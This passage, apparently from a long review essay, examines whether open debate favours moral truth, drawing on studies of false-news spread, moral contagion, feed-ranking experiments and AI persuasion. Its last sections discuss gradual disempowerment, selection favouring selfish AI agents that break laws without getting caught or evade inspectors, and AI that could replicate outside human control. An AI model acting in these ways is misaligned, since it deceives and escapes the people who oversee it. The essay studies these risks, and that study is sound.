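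They also reported that false stories spread through longer chains from person to person. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, found that this difference disappears when we compare only posts that were reshared the same number of times. They concluded that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are.

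An invented example shows how much a difference in infectiousness can affect the spread of a story. Suppose 100 people see each tweet, and each of them retweets a true story with a probability of 0.5% and a false one with a probability of 0.85%, which is 70% higher. On average, a tweet then leads directly to 0.5 retweets if the story is true and 0.85 if it is false. The average chain contains 2 tweets for the true story, 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), and nearly 7 for the false one, 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85). The expected number of retweets ten steps from the original is about 200 times higher for the false story (0.85¹⁰ against 0.5¹⁰). Yet chains of equal size would look alike whether the story was true or false. The reanalysis therefore changes the explanation, but false stories still spread further.

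A more serious limitation is that fact-checkers investigate stories that someone doubts, so the sample omits the many true reports that nobody disputed. To check whether this mattered, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students judge 13,240 chains that no fact-checker had examined, and the results were nearly identical. But a rumour-detection program had selected those chains, so undisputed true reports were probably still missing.

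Counting chains separately may also understate how far the truth travels. True stories were more likely than false ones to start more than 1,000 separate chains, because many people posted them independently. A 2014 study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true ones got more shares each. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that study less definitive because it was smaller and predates the rise of false news after 2013. Their own study is good evidence that truth has no advantage in retweets when a claim is in dispute, but it does not show that most of what people read on Twitter was false.

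### Do moral words make messages spread?

Nobody can sort moral opinions into true and false in this way, so researchers have asked which moral messages people share. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". Each additional word of this kind in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion.

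Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced this result in the original data, then applied the same method to tweets on six other topics. They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that people share tweets because the tweets contain the letters X, Y and Z.

The table gives their results as ratios, so 1.15 means 15% more sharing for each extra word or letter, and 0.91 means 9% less. "Unclear" marks a ratio that chance could explain. The last column comes from a later study, *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to judge whether tweets had moral content.

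| Subject of the tweets | Each moral-emotional word | Each X, Y or Z | Moral content, judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 3.35 |
| #MeToo | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.92 |
| Mueller report | 1.28 | 1.12 | 3.33 |
| 2016 US election | 1.02 (unclear) | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| Brexit | 0.89 (unclear) | 1.00 (unclear) | 2.48 |
| Women's March | 1.01 (unclear) | 0.89 | 1.03 (unclear) |

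Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing on only two of the six subjects. On COVID-19, the association disappeared once Burton and colleagues controlled for factors such as follower count. The letters were associated with more sharing on four subjects, and predicted it better than moral-emotional words alone on five. Burton and colleagues argue that in data this large and messy, reasonable choices about what to control for can produce a positive effect, a negative one or none. They don't claim that moral contagion is unreal, and they mention laboratory work that seems to support it.

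The team that proposed moral contagion responded with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the original study on 849,266 messages, with a plan registered in advance, and found 15% more sharing for each moral-emotional word. The paper also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated a 12% increase per word, with a margin of error from 6% to 19% (another version of the abstract gives 13%). At 12% per word, a message that would otherwise get 100 shares gets about 140 if it contains three such words.

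This makes it very likely that the link exists on average, but pooling correlations cannot show that the words cause the sharing. A tweet about a massacre contains the word "kill" because people died, and others might share it however it was worded. Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, report experiments in which moral-emotional language caused people to say they would share a message, though they may not actually share what they say they would.

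The language model's judgments give much larger effects, though a rating of a whole tweet is not comparable with a count of words. They also turn the negative result for #MeToo into a positive one. Better measurement hardly explains these changes, since the model agreed with human readers about whether a tweet was moral 72% of the time, against 70% for the better of two standard word lists. Cheng and colleagues describe the project as unfinished. Subject matter also seems to be important. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional language spread widely on Chinese social media when people framed an issue in terms of individuals, but the effect weakened or reversed on questions of how institutions are run.

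### Why moral ideas are harder to test than news

Fact-checkers can look up whether a politician said something. But a panel of respected Englishmen asked in 1700 whether slavery was just might have agreed as closely as the six websites did, and their agreement would have come from a shared upbringing.

Sharing an idea is also different from believing it. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) compares sharing news to gossip, which people pass on for social reasons. Mistaking a false story for a true one gives people no reason to share it more eagerly than a true story, so something else, perhaps its strangeness, must explain why false stories spread faster. Rathje and Van Bavel add in *Psychology of virality* that the most widely shared content is often not widely liked. People may also share moral messages to show loyalty. In Brady and Van Bavel's experiments,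 people who shared moral-emotional messages seemed more committed to their own party but less open-minded to the other side. Retweet counts also partly reflect what a platform's software showed people.

It is also unclear whether the spread of outrage is a problem. Counting moral-emotional words would not distinguish Harriet Beecher Stowe's antislavery novel from a racist pamphlet. If Anderson is right that protest has to unsettle the powerful before they reflect, an audience that responded only to calm prose would miss a great deal. The spread of outrage would count against open debate if unwarranted outrage spread just as well as warranted outrage.

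Researchers could test part of this by comparing posts about accusations that later proved true with posts about accusations that proved false, because outrage at something that never happened is mistaken on any view of morality. Vosoughi and colleagues took a small step in this direction when they found that false stories on Twitter drew more disgust than true ones. Some of the moral feeling there was therefore a response to things that had not occurred.

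### In defence of open debate

Some defenders of free speech have stopped claiming that truth wins. An article from FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, notes that flat-Earth theories survive overwhelming evidence. It proposes that the main value of free speech is that it lets us see the world as it is, including what other people really think. A society can do little about a cruel view if it doesn't know how many of its members hold it. But online debate gives a distorted picture. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that users overestimated others' outrage, especially users who relied heavily on social media to learn about politics. This made groups seem more hostile and extreme.

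A better defence is that retweets measure the wrong period. Most people who share a rumour may forget it within days, while what a society believes after thirty years of argument depends on which claims survive criticism. Correction does seem to work when it reaches people. On X, formerly Twitter, users can write notes correcting a post, and the platform displays the notes that other users rate as helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* reports that these notes sizably reduced engagement with the posts. But a note that corrects a factual error, such as which war a photograph comes from, cannot settle whether the war is just.

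Censors also make mistakes. In the 1830s, several Southern states made it a crime to circulate antislavery writing, suppressing the view that nearly everyone now thinks correct. When a whole society shares a prejudice, its censors usually share it too, and they can stop the few dissenters who might have corrected it. Authorities are sometimes wiser than custom, as the Manchu court was about foot-binding, but nobody at the time had a reliable way to tell which authorities those were. When open debate leads to the wrong answer, dissenters are at least free to try again.

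Testing Mill's claim about the long run would take decades of surveys that put the same moral questions to people in many countries, along with records of how freely people there could argue and which side had more money. If open debate finds moral truth, opinion should move the same way in free countries whoever owns the newspapers, and should move less under censorship. People should also abandon a view when the disasters its defenders predicted fail to happen. If the catchiest ideas win instead, opinion should follow the side with the most vivid stories and drift back when public attention moves on.

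Even good data would be hard to interpret. Countries with free debate also tend to be richer and safer, which may itself change moral views, and they copy one another. Irish voters reversed their position on abortion after decades of open debate, but people who disagree about abortion will disagree about whether that was progress. Surveys record which view won, but a researcher would need a separate measure, such as harm to the people living under the norm, to judge whether it deserved to win.

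The history of slavery shows how hard it is to separate the influence of debate from that of interests. Britain, which had a fairly free press, gave up slavery more readily than the American South, which censored abolitionists. Mill would have expected this, but white Southerners also had far more to lose. A fairer test would be a community that depended on slaves but could hear the arguments against slavery. The Quakers of Virginia come close, and they resisted the antislavery conclusion that Pennsylvania Quakers had accepted.

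## Ranking algorithms: experiments on live platforms

How often people share a post depends partly on how many of them the platform shows it to. Facebook, X, TikTok and similar platforms decide this mainly by engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep watching. Researchers test its effects by comparing it with other ways of ordering posts. As stand-ins for moral truth, they mostly measure whether users say they want to see a post and how warmly users feel towards supporters of the other political party. Neither measure is very close to moral truth, because people can want to see lies and coldness towards a party may be justified.

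### From candidate posts to a score

When a user opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely she is to take various actions on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of action in April 2023, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen for that action, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals near the top.

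Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a repost 2 and a reply 10. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score | Users who say they want such posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse explains a new hospital rule | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.24 | 70% |
| A stranger insults the user's party | 5% | 4% | 5% | 0.63 | 30% |

The nurse's post scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 + 0.01 × 10, or 0.24. The insult scores 0.63, mostly because people reply to it, and an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one. The nurse's post would rank first only if the weight on replies, which can be set without reading either post, were below 0.25.

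### Fast selection on what people say

Engagement ranking is largely undirected because, although engineers choose the weights, nobody chooses which moral views gain followers as a result. It resembles breeding hens for the number of eggs each one laid, which also produced aggressive birds that nobody wanted.

People can see within hours which of their posts got a response. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes how people who want attention and status repeat the behaviour that algorithms reward. The algorithms then learn from the responses to the new posts. The review uses Facebook's changes of metric to show how little control engineers have over the results.

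Suppose that 20% of the posts on some subject are angry, that the software shows each angry post to twice as many people as a calm one, and that authors copy each kind of post in proportion to how often they see it. The angry share rises to 33% after one round of copying, 50% after two and 80% after four. A round might take a week, whereas customs such as foot-binding took a generation to pass from mothers to daughters.

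In this example, a calm person may write angrily because it works, and another may stop posting, even if nobody becomes angrier. Ranking selects the values people express, which can change much faster than the values they hold.

### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli and colleagues tested whether real rankings work like the invented ranking. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

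The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. The recent tweets show what users would have seen based only on whom they chose to follow, so ranking seems to have added anger beyond what people had chosen.

Overall, users wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (by 0.18). The invented example therefore fits politics better than it fits jokes or sport. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and each judged only about twenty tweets.

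### Switching the ranking off in 2020

During the 2020 American presidential election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change consenting users' feeds for three months. Meta could not block the findings. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested showing the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Another experiment removed reshared posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested showing people fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The table combines these papers' figures with those in summaries by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (2023) and Princeton SPIA (2023).

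| Change to the feed | Participants | What they saw | What they knew and thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | On Facebook, 43% less uncivil content and 69% more from untrustworthy sources | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less than half as much political news | Less knowledge of the news, but no significant change in polarisation |
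| Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 36% of content from like-minded sources, against 54% | No measurable change on eight attitudes |

People shown the newest posts first also spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those who kept the usual ranking, so engagement ranking does hold people's attention. They saw less abuse but more unreliable material, so replacing engagement ranking with time order is not a simple improvement.

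### Re-ranking hostile posts on X

Switching a feed to time order changes everything in it at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only the hostile political posts. It ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 users of X. A language model scored political posts on eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

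After three days without changes, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile posts far down some people's feeds for a week. Those people's feelings towards the other party were then 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group's, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, the researchers put extra hostile posts near the top, and participants' feelings became 2.5 degrees colder. They compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility.

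The warming could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The researchers surveyed people the day after the treatment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Participants had little reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling did not show up in the survey afterwards. Moving the posts had no detectable effect on how much people used X.

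### Switching the ranking on

X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this setting to run an experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Around a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study people who switched in either direction.

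Participants who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. About 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also had a less favourable view of Ukraine's president. Switching in the other direction did not change people's political views. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

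The most likely explanation for the difference is that people keep following the accounts they find through the algorithm. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to their chronological feeds at the end, those feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the study did not measure, such as a desire for control, and may react differently to the same posts.

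The feed setting changed people's views on Ukraine, even though it has no bearing on who is right. That alone does not prove their new views were worse, since a briefing in a deliberative poll also changes people's views and may do so by informing them. But better information is an unlikely explanation here, because posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed and posts from political activists were 27% more common.

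These findings support only limited conclusions about engagement ranking in general because, as Gauthier and colleagues note, the effects depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences. If an owner tilts the ranking towards one side, the result no longer comes from an undirected process.

### Why feeds change more than opinions

The experiments found that ranking strongly affects what people see, but their results conflict on whether it affects what people think. Part of this conflict may be only apparent. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about the size of the shift on current issues that Gauthier and colleagues found, but they could have missed smaller ones.

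The experiments also measured different kinds of opinion. The University of St.Gallen, where one of Gauthier's colleagues works, suggests that views on current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. On Facebook, political content made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, so even a large change to the feed altered only a small part of what people learned about politics.

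The 2020 experiments started after years of ranking. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, argued in an interview that many users had already joined huge groups by then, which would have flooded a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023). This fits the results on X, where switching the ranking off changed nothing because people kept following the accounts they had acquired. Experiments in which people stop using Facebook also remove the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one such experiment from 2018 that reduced polarisation.

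The experiments also changed the feeds of only a few people, so participants still saw posts from friends whose feeds had not changed. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, lists this among the researchers' own explanations for finding no effect. People also kept writing posts for the old ranking. The experiments therefore cannot show what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

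If everyone switched, the effects might be much larger, because authors who could no longer gain an audience through insults would have less reason to write them. But the most hostile authors might move to another platform and take their readers with them.

Even the effect on engagement may depend on when researchers measure it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed on X and found that it increased engagement in about a third of the months. An experiment run in one of those months could mislead a company about how much engagement it would lose by switching.

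### Other ways to rank posts

The largest test of alternative ranking rules came from a competition in which researchers proposed rules and a panel of experts judged them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested three of the entries and two rules of their own on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension applied the rules for up to six months around the 2024 election, while a control group kept the platforms' own ranking.

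- **Constructive posts first.** The extension moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- **Constructive posts first, hostile ones last.** It also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- **Agreement across parties.** It replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- **Broken stereotypes.** It replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took conservative positions, or the reverse.
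- **More news.** It added articles from 95 credible news organisations of varied politics.

Hostility between parties fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five rules. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Only adding news (0.044) and moving hostile posts down and constructive ones up (0.042) had clear effects by themselves. Ranking by agreement across parties, which many people consider the most promising idea, had no statistically clear effect on hostility.

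The companies lost little user time under the rules. Users spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the rules added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy for opponents, well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

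These effects are tiny, perhaps partly because the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and could not change what authors wrote. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes and found clear effects on three, so chance could explain the hostility result more easily than if they had tested only hostility. The main support for that result is that Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with a different method.

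Platforms could also rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by building each participant a feed of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the participant most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry than Twitter's and contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. They also included fewer tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, attacks on the other side fell too, without an increase in like-minded content.

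Each of these rules would have handled the debate over slavery badly. A planter ranking posts by his own wishes would have seen none from abolitionists. A rule that rewards agreement across opposed groups would have favoured posts that planters and their opponents both liked, such as news of the harvest, and ranked appeals to end slavery low until most planters accepted them. An abolitionist who denounced planters and rejected every compromise could have scored as hostile on Piccardi and colleagues' features. Less hostility is useful for a society that has to settle disputes peacefully, but a ranking that reduces it may also hide people who are right to be angry.

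### Slow changes in moral values

None of these experiments lasted longer than about six months, whereas the moral changes that matter most, such as the turn against slavery, took decades. The researchers asked about political opponents, candidates and issues in the news. A feed could slowly change whom people think it acceptable to mock, or whether they think about prisoners and foreigners at all, without changing their party loyalty, and these questions would not detect it.

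Experiments with random assignment also cannot detect effects that ranking has had on everyone. If engagement ranking has made a whole society harsher over fifteen years, both groups in an experiment start out equally harsh. Chronological feeds don't solve this problem, as Milli and colleagues point out, because they contain posts by people who have already learned what the ranking rewards.

A better experiment would change the ranking for one whole country at a time, in random order, and ask the same people the same moral questions for ten years. Only the platforms could do this, and they have been giving researchers less access. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes how hard the substitutes are to use. Browser extensions require technical skill, money and willing users, and imitation platforms struggle to offer the variety of posts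 that keeps people scrolling on real ones.

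## Culture made and passed on by AI systems

The ranking systems on Facebook and X choose among posts that people have written. Language models can also write posts, summarise them for readers and reply to them, so an idea could spread without any person finding it true, useful or even interesting. Some researchers fear that competition among AI systems, and among the ideas they pass on, will then work against human values. These researchers mostly use what people want as a stand-in for moral truth. Experiments on persuasion use a different one, the accuracy of a persuader's factual claims.

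### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. They do not judge whether these systems are just. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so most firms have to sell things that working people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

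If AI systems do most of this work more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does people's power as customers. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content, much as states that live on oil revenue depend less on theirs. Incentives that already harm people, such as the profit in addictive products, do more damage because AI systems act on them more effectively. Companies that gain from automation can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, so people's losses spread beyond the economy. Eventually people can no longer control resources or affect what happens to them. Firms' and governments' fear of falling behind their rivals is enough to cause this, even if no AI system seeks power.

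This argument overstates how well being needed has protected people. The planters of Saint-Domingue depended on enslaved workers for nearly everything they produced, yet treated them brutally. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such systems have produced abhorrent results, but think they eventually collapse if they fail to support basic human needs. Slavery, however, lasted for thousands of years. Being needed helps people mainly when they can refuse to work, as strikers can and slaves seldom could. AI could take that power from strikers too, and people would lose a means of defending themselves, though one that never guaranteed good treatment.

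### Culture without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues draw on Boyd and Richerson's account of how cultural norms spread. Harmful beliefs can spread as well as useful ones, but a belief that ruins a community usually disappears along with it. Very harmful practices can still persist if they don't destroy the community, as foot-binding did without wiping out the families that practised it.

AI could remove even that limit. If AI systems write most stories and messages and also choose which ones people see, the ideas easiest for AI systems to reproduce will gain an advantage, however they affect people. An ideology could then keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers.

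One small example dates from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instruction could bring out similar behaviour even in another company's model. But people spread the story because it fascinated them, and AI companies now usually modify their chatbots to prevent this behaviour.

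Speed is a separate danger. Societies took decades to grow wary of spam and online radicalisation, but AI systems could test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory before people learned to resist one.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to welcome much of the change. A chatbot can offer more patience and affection than most friends can, and anyone who avoids AI may lose touch with a culture that depends on it. In a milder outcome, human culture flourishes but loses influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within modern states.

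*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because people govern the economy and the state by values they learn from it. The paper claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Experiments on live platforms do not support so strong a claim, although they could not have detected society-wide effects. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

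### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary reasoning to the AI systems themselves. Natural selection requires variants that pass on their traits and spread at different rates. Companies already use different AI systems, build new systems from old ones and copy those that do well. Hendrycks argues that competition may shape AI more than its designers' intentions do, and that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. An AI system that helps engineers build cleverer successors that nobody can understand is selfish in this sense, whatever its motives.

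In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company tells its AI agent not to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. Even if some developers build trustworthy systems, others will build less trustworthy ones that outcompete them.

The spread of corner-cutting among AI agents depends on whether people can detect it and want to stop it. In an invented example, 1% of agents cut corners and earn 5% more than honest agents, and companies copy each kind in proportion to its earnings whenever they replace their agents. Corner-cutting agents become the majority after 95 replacements, which takes 95 years if companies replace their agents annually but less than two years if they do so weekly. If inspectors also find and remove 6% of the corner-cutting agents each time, those agents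 become rarer instead.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, expect people to stay in charge of selection. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose which animals reproduce and can favour docile ones. The more that intelligent planners direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI systems. But they share Hendrycks's worry about AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human control.

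Domestication can also go wrong while the breeder is in charge. Farmers who bred the hens that laid the most eggs also got hens that bullied other hens. Buyers who choose AI systems by how much money the systems earn, or by how pleasant they are to talk to, could likewise get unintended traits.

The argument continued in the journal PNAS in 2026. In April, a team of researchers warned about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, where one of them works, said such systems "may soon emerge". In their abstract (reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*), the researchers propose restricting AI systems' ability to replicate and changing the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. The title of Boudry's July reply describes such AI as "not yet a Darwinian threat" (quoted in prior probability's *Is evolvable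 AI a threat?*). The two sides disagree mainly about how close AI is to reproducing without human choice.

The table separates what evidence already supports in these arguments from what remains a forecast.

| Claim | Evidence so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens | AI will do most of the work that people do now |
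| Culture can harm the people who carry it | Foot-binding lasted for centuries | Harmful ideas will spread without human carriers |
| Selection acts on AI systems | Companies build varied systems and copy successful ones | Selection will outweigh what developers and buyers want |
| Selection favours selfishness | Cheats can outdo honest traders within a group | Selfish AI systems will outcompete trustworthy ones |

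### Stories passed between language models

Researchers can simulate culture among AI systems by having them pass stories along a chain, as in the game of telephone. The 2024 paper *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* describes a chain of 50 AI agents without assigned personalities. Periods when the story stayed the same alternated with periods when it changed. Earlier experiments and models of human culture had found similar bursts of change. The evidence is slight, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

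*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) introduces a way to measure attractors, the points that different stories converge towards as they are retold. An attractor has a position, such as a degree of cheerfulness, and a strength from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the strongest possible pull). Even a weak pull can matter over a long chain of retellings. If each retelling moves a story's tone a tenth of the way towards the attractor, ten retellings remove about 65% of the difference in tone between a grim story and a cheerful one, and fifty remove more than 99%.

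Human storytellers also pull stories towards attractors, but a few AI models could exert the same pull on millions of people. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI already subtly guides what people write by suggesting phrases. If people's moral opinions converge in the same way, a majority vote will carry less information. In the voting models, even a little copying of an opinion leader could make large majorities unreliable, and a widely used chatbot could become an opinion leader.

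Influence on wording does not prove influence on moral views, though. A direct test would randomly assign people to write about a moral question with one model, with a choice of several models, or alone. Researchers would compare the range of positions in the three groups, then ask everyone the same question months later without a model's help. Studying norms requires a different design because agents in a chain never have to cooperate. The agents would need to benefit from agreeing, as drivers do when they choose a side of the road, and researchers would have to check whether the resulting norm also served the people it affected.

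### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest experimental evidence concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which it was. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

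The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI systems moved it. The elite debaters included four world champions, and the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to all the human persuaders except the random members of the public.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points gained | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
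| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it can produce information. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' pace and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the AI systems' checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

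Accuracy mattered less than the number of checkable claims, which accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness across human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between humans and AI because the researchers did not randomly assign true and false claims.

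In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, a remainder that chance could explain. They found no lasting effect on donations. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not carry over to arguments with a friend or a priest.

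### Persuasion and the marketplace of ideas

Open debate favours true opinions only if being true helps them win. In these conversations, making more claims made persuaders more effective, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. AI can therefore spread an idea further without making it any more likely to be true. Listeners have even less help judging the moral part of an argument, because fact-checkers cannot check it.

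If both sides use equally persuasive AI systems, their advantages may roughly cancel out, leaving the result to depend on whatever else influenced the debate before. If one side can pay for more conversations, its view will gain ground whether or not it is right. Hackenburg and colleagues say that even when everyone has equal access, AI companies could tilt a debate by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. But they think cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. With such systems, antislavery Quakers could have answered the planters' pamphlets in conversations with individual readers, but the planters could have paid for more conversations.

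### AI as a philosophy tutor

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) shares much of Hayek's trust in undirected processes. He values science and markets above all because they keep correcting themselves as the world changes. He worries that AI advisers will steer people towards whatever a central designer thinks best for them. Even well-meant steering would give people fewer chances to learn from situations the designer did not foresee. It would also be hard to criticise, because people who were each steered differently would have no shared experience to discuss.

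Koralus proposes AI systems that behave like good philosophy tutors, who make sure that students consider the main questions but let them reach their own conclusions. He wants people to reach "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which further relevant questions would not change their judgment. For example, a hurried customer who orders a dish because an app labels it popular might not stand by the choice after thinking about what he wanted to eat. Users would control their own AI systems, keep their thoughts private and choose among competing products.

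Koralus cites a 2024 study in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper which found that language models can also effectively persuade people to believe such theories. Whether AI helps people find the truth therefore depends partly on the instructions it receives.

The proposal is weakest on moral questions that a whole community neglects. In Koralus's design, some of the relevant questions come from communities of truth-seekers that each user chooses to join. A planter in Barbados would have joined other planters, who asked about the price of sugar and the risk of revolt, and his belief in slavery could have survived all their questions. Koralus accepts that decentralisation does not guarantee openness to new ideas. Buyers may also prefer an AI system that flatters them, as Goldman and Cox said of newspaper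 readers. Koralus's tutor would most help people willing to hear questions from outside their own circle.

### Could competition among AI systems cure cultural drift?

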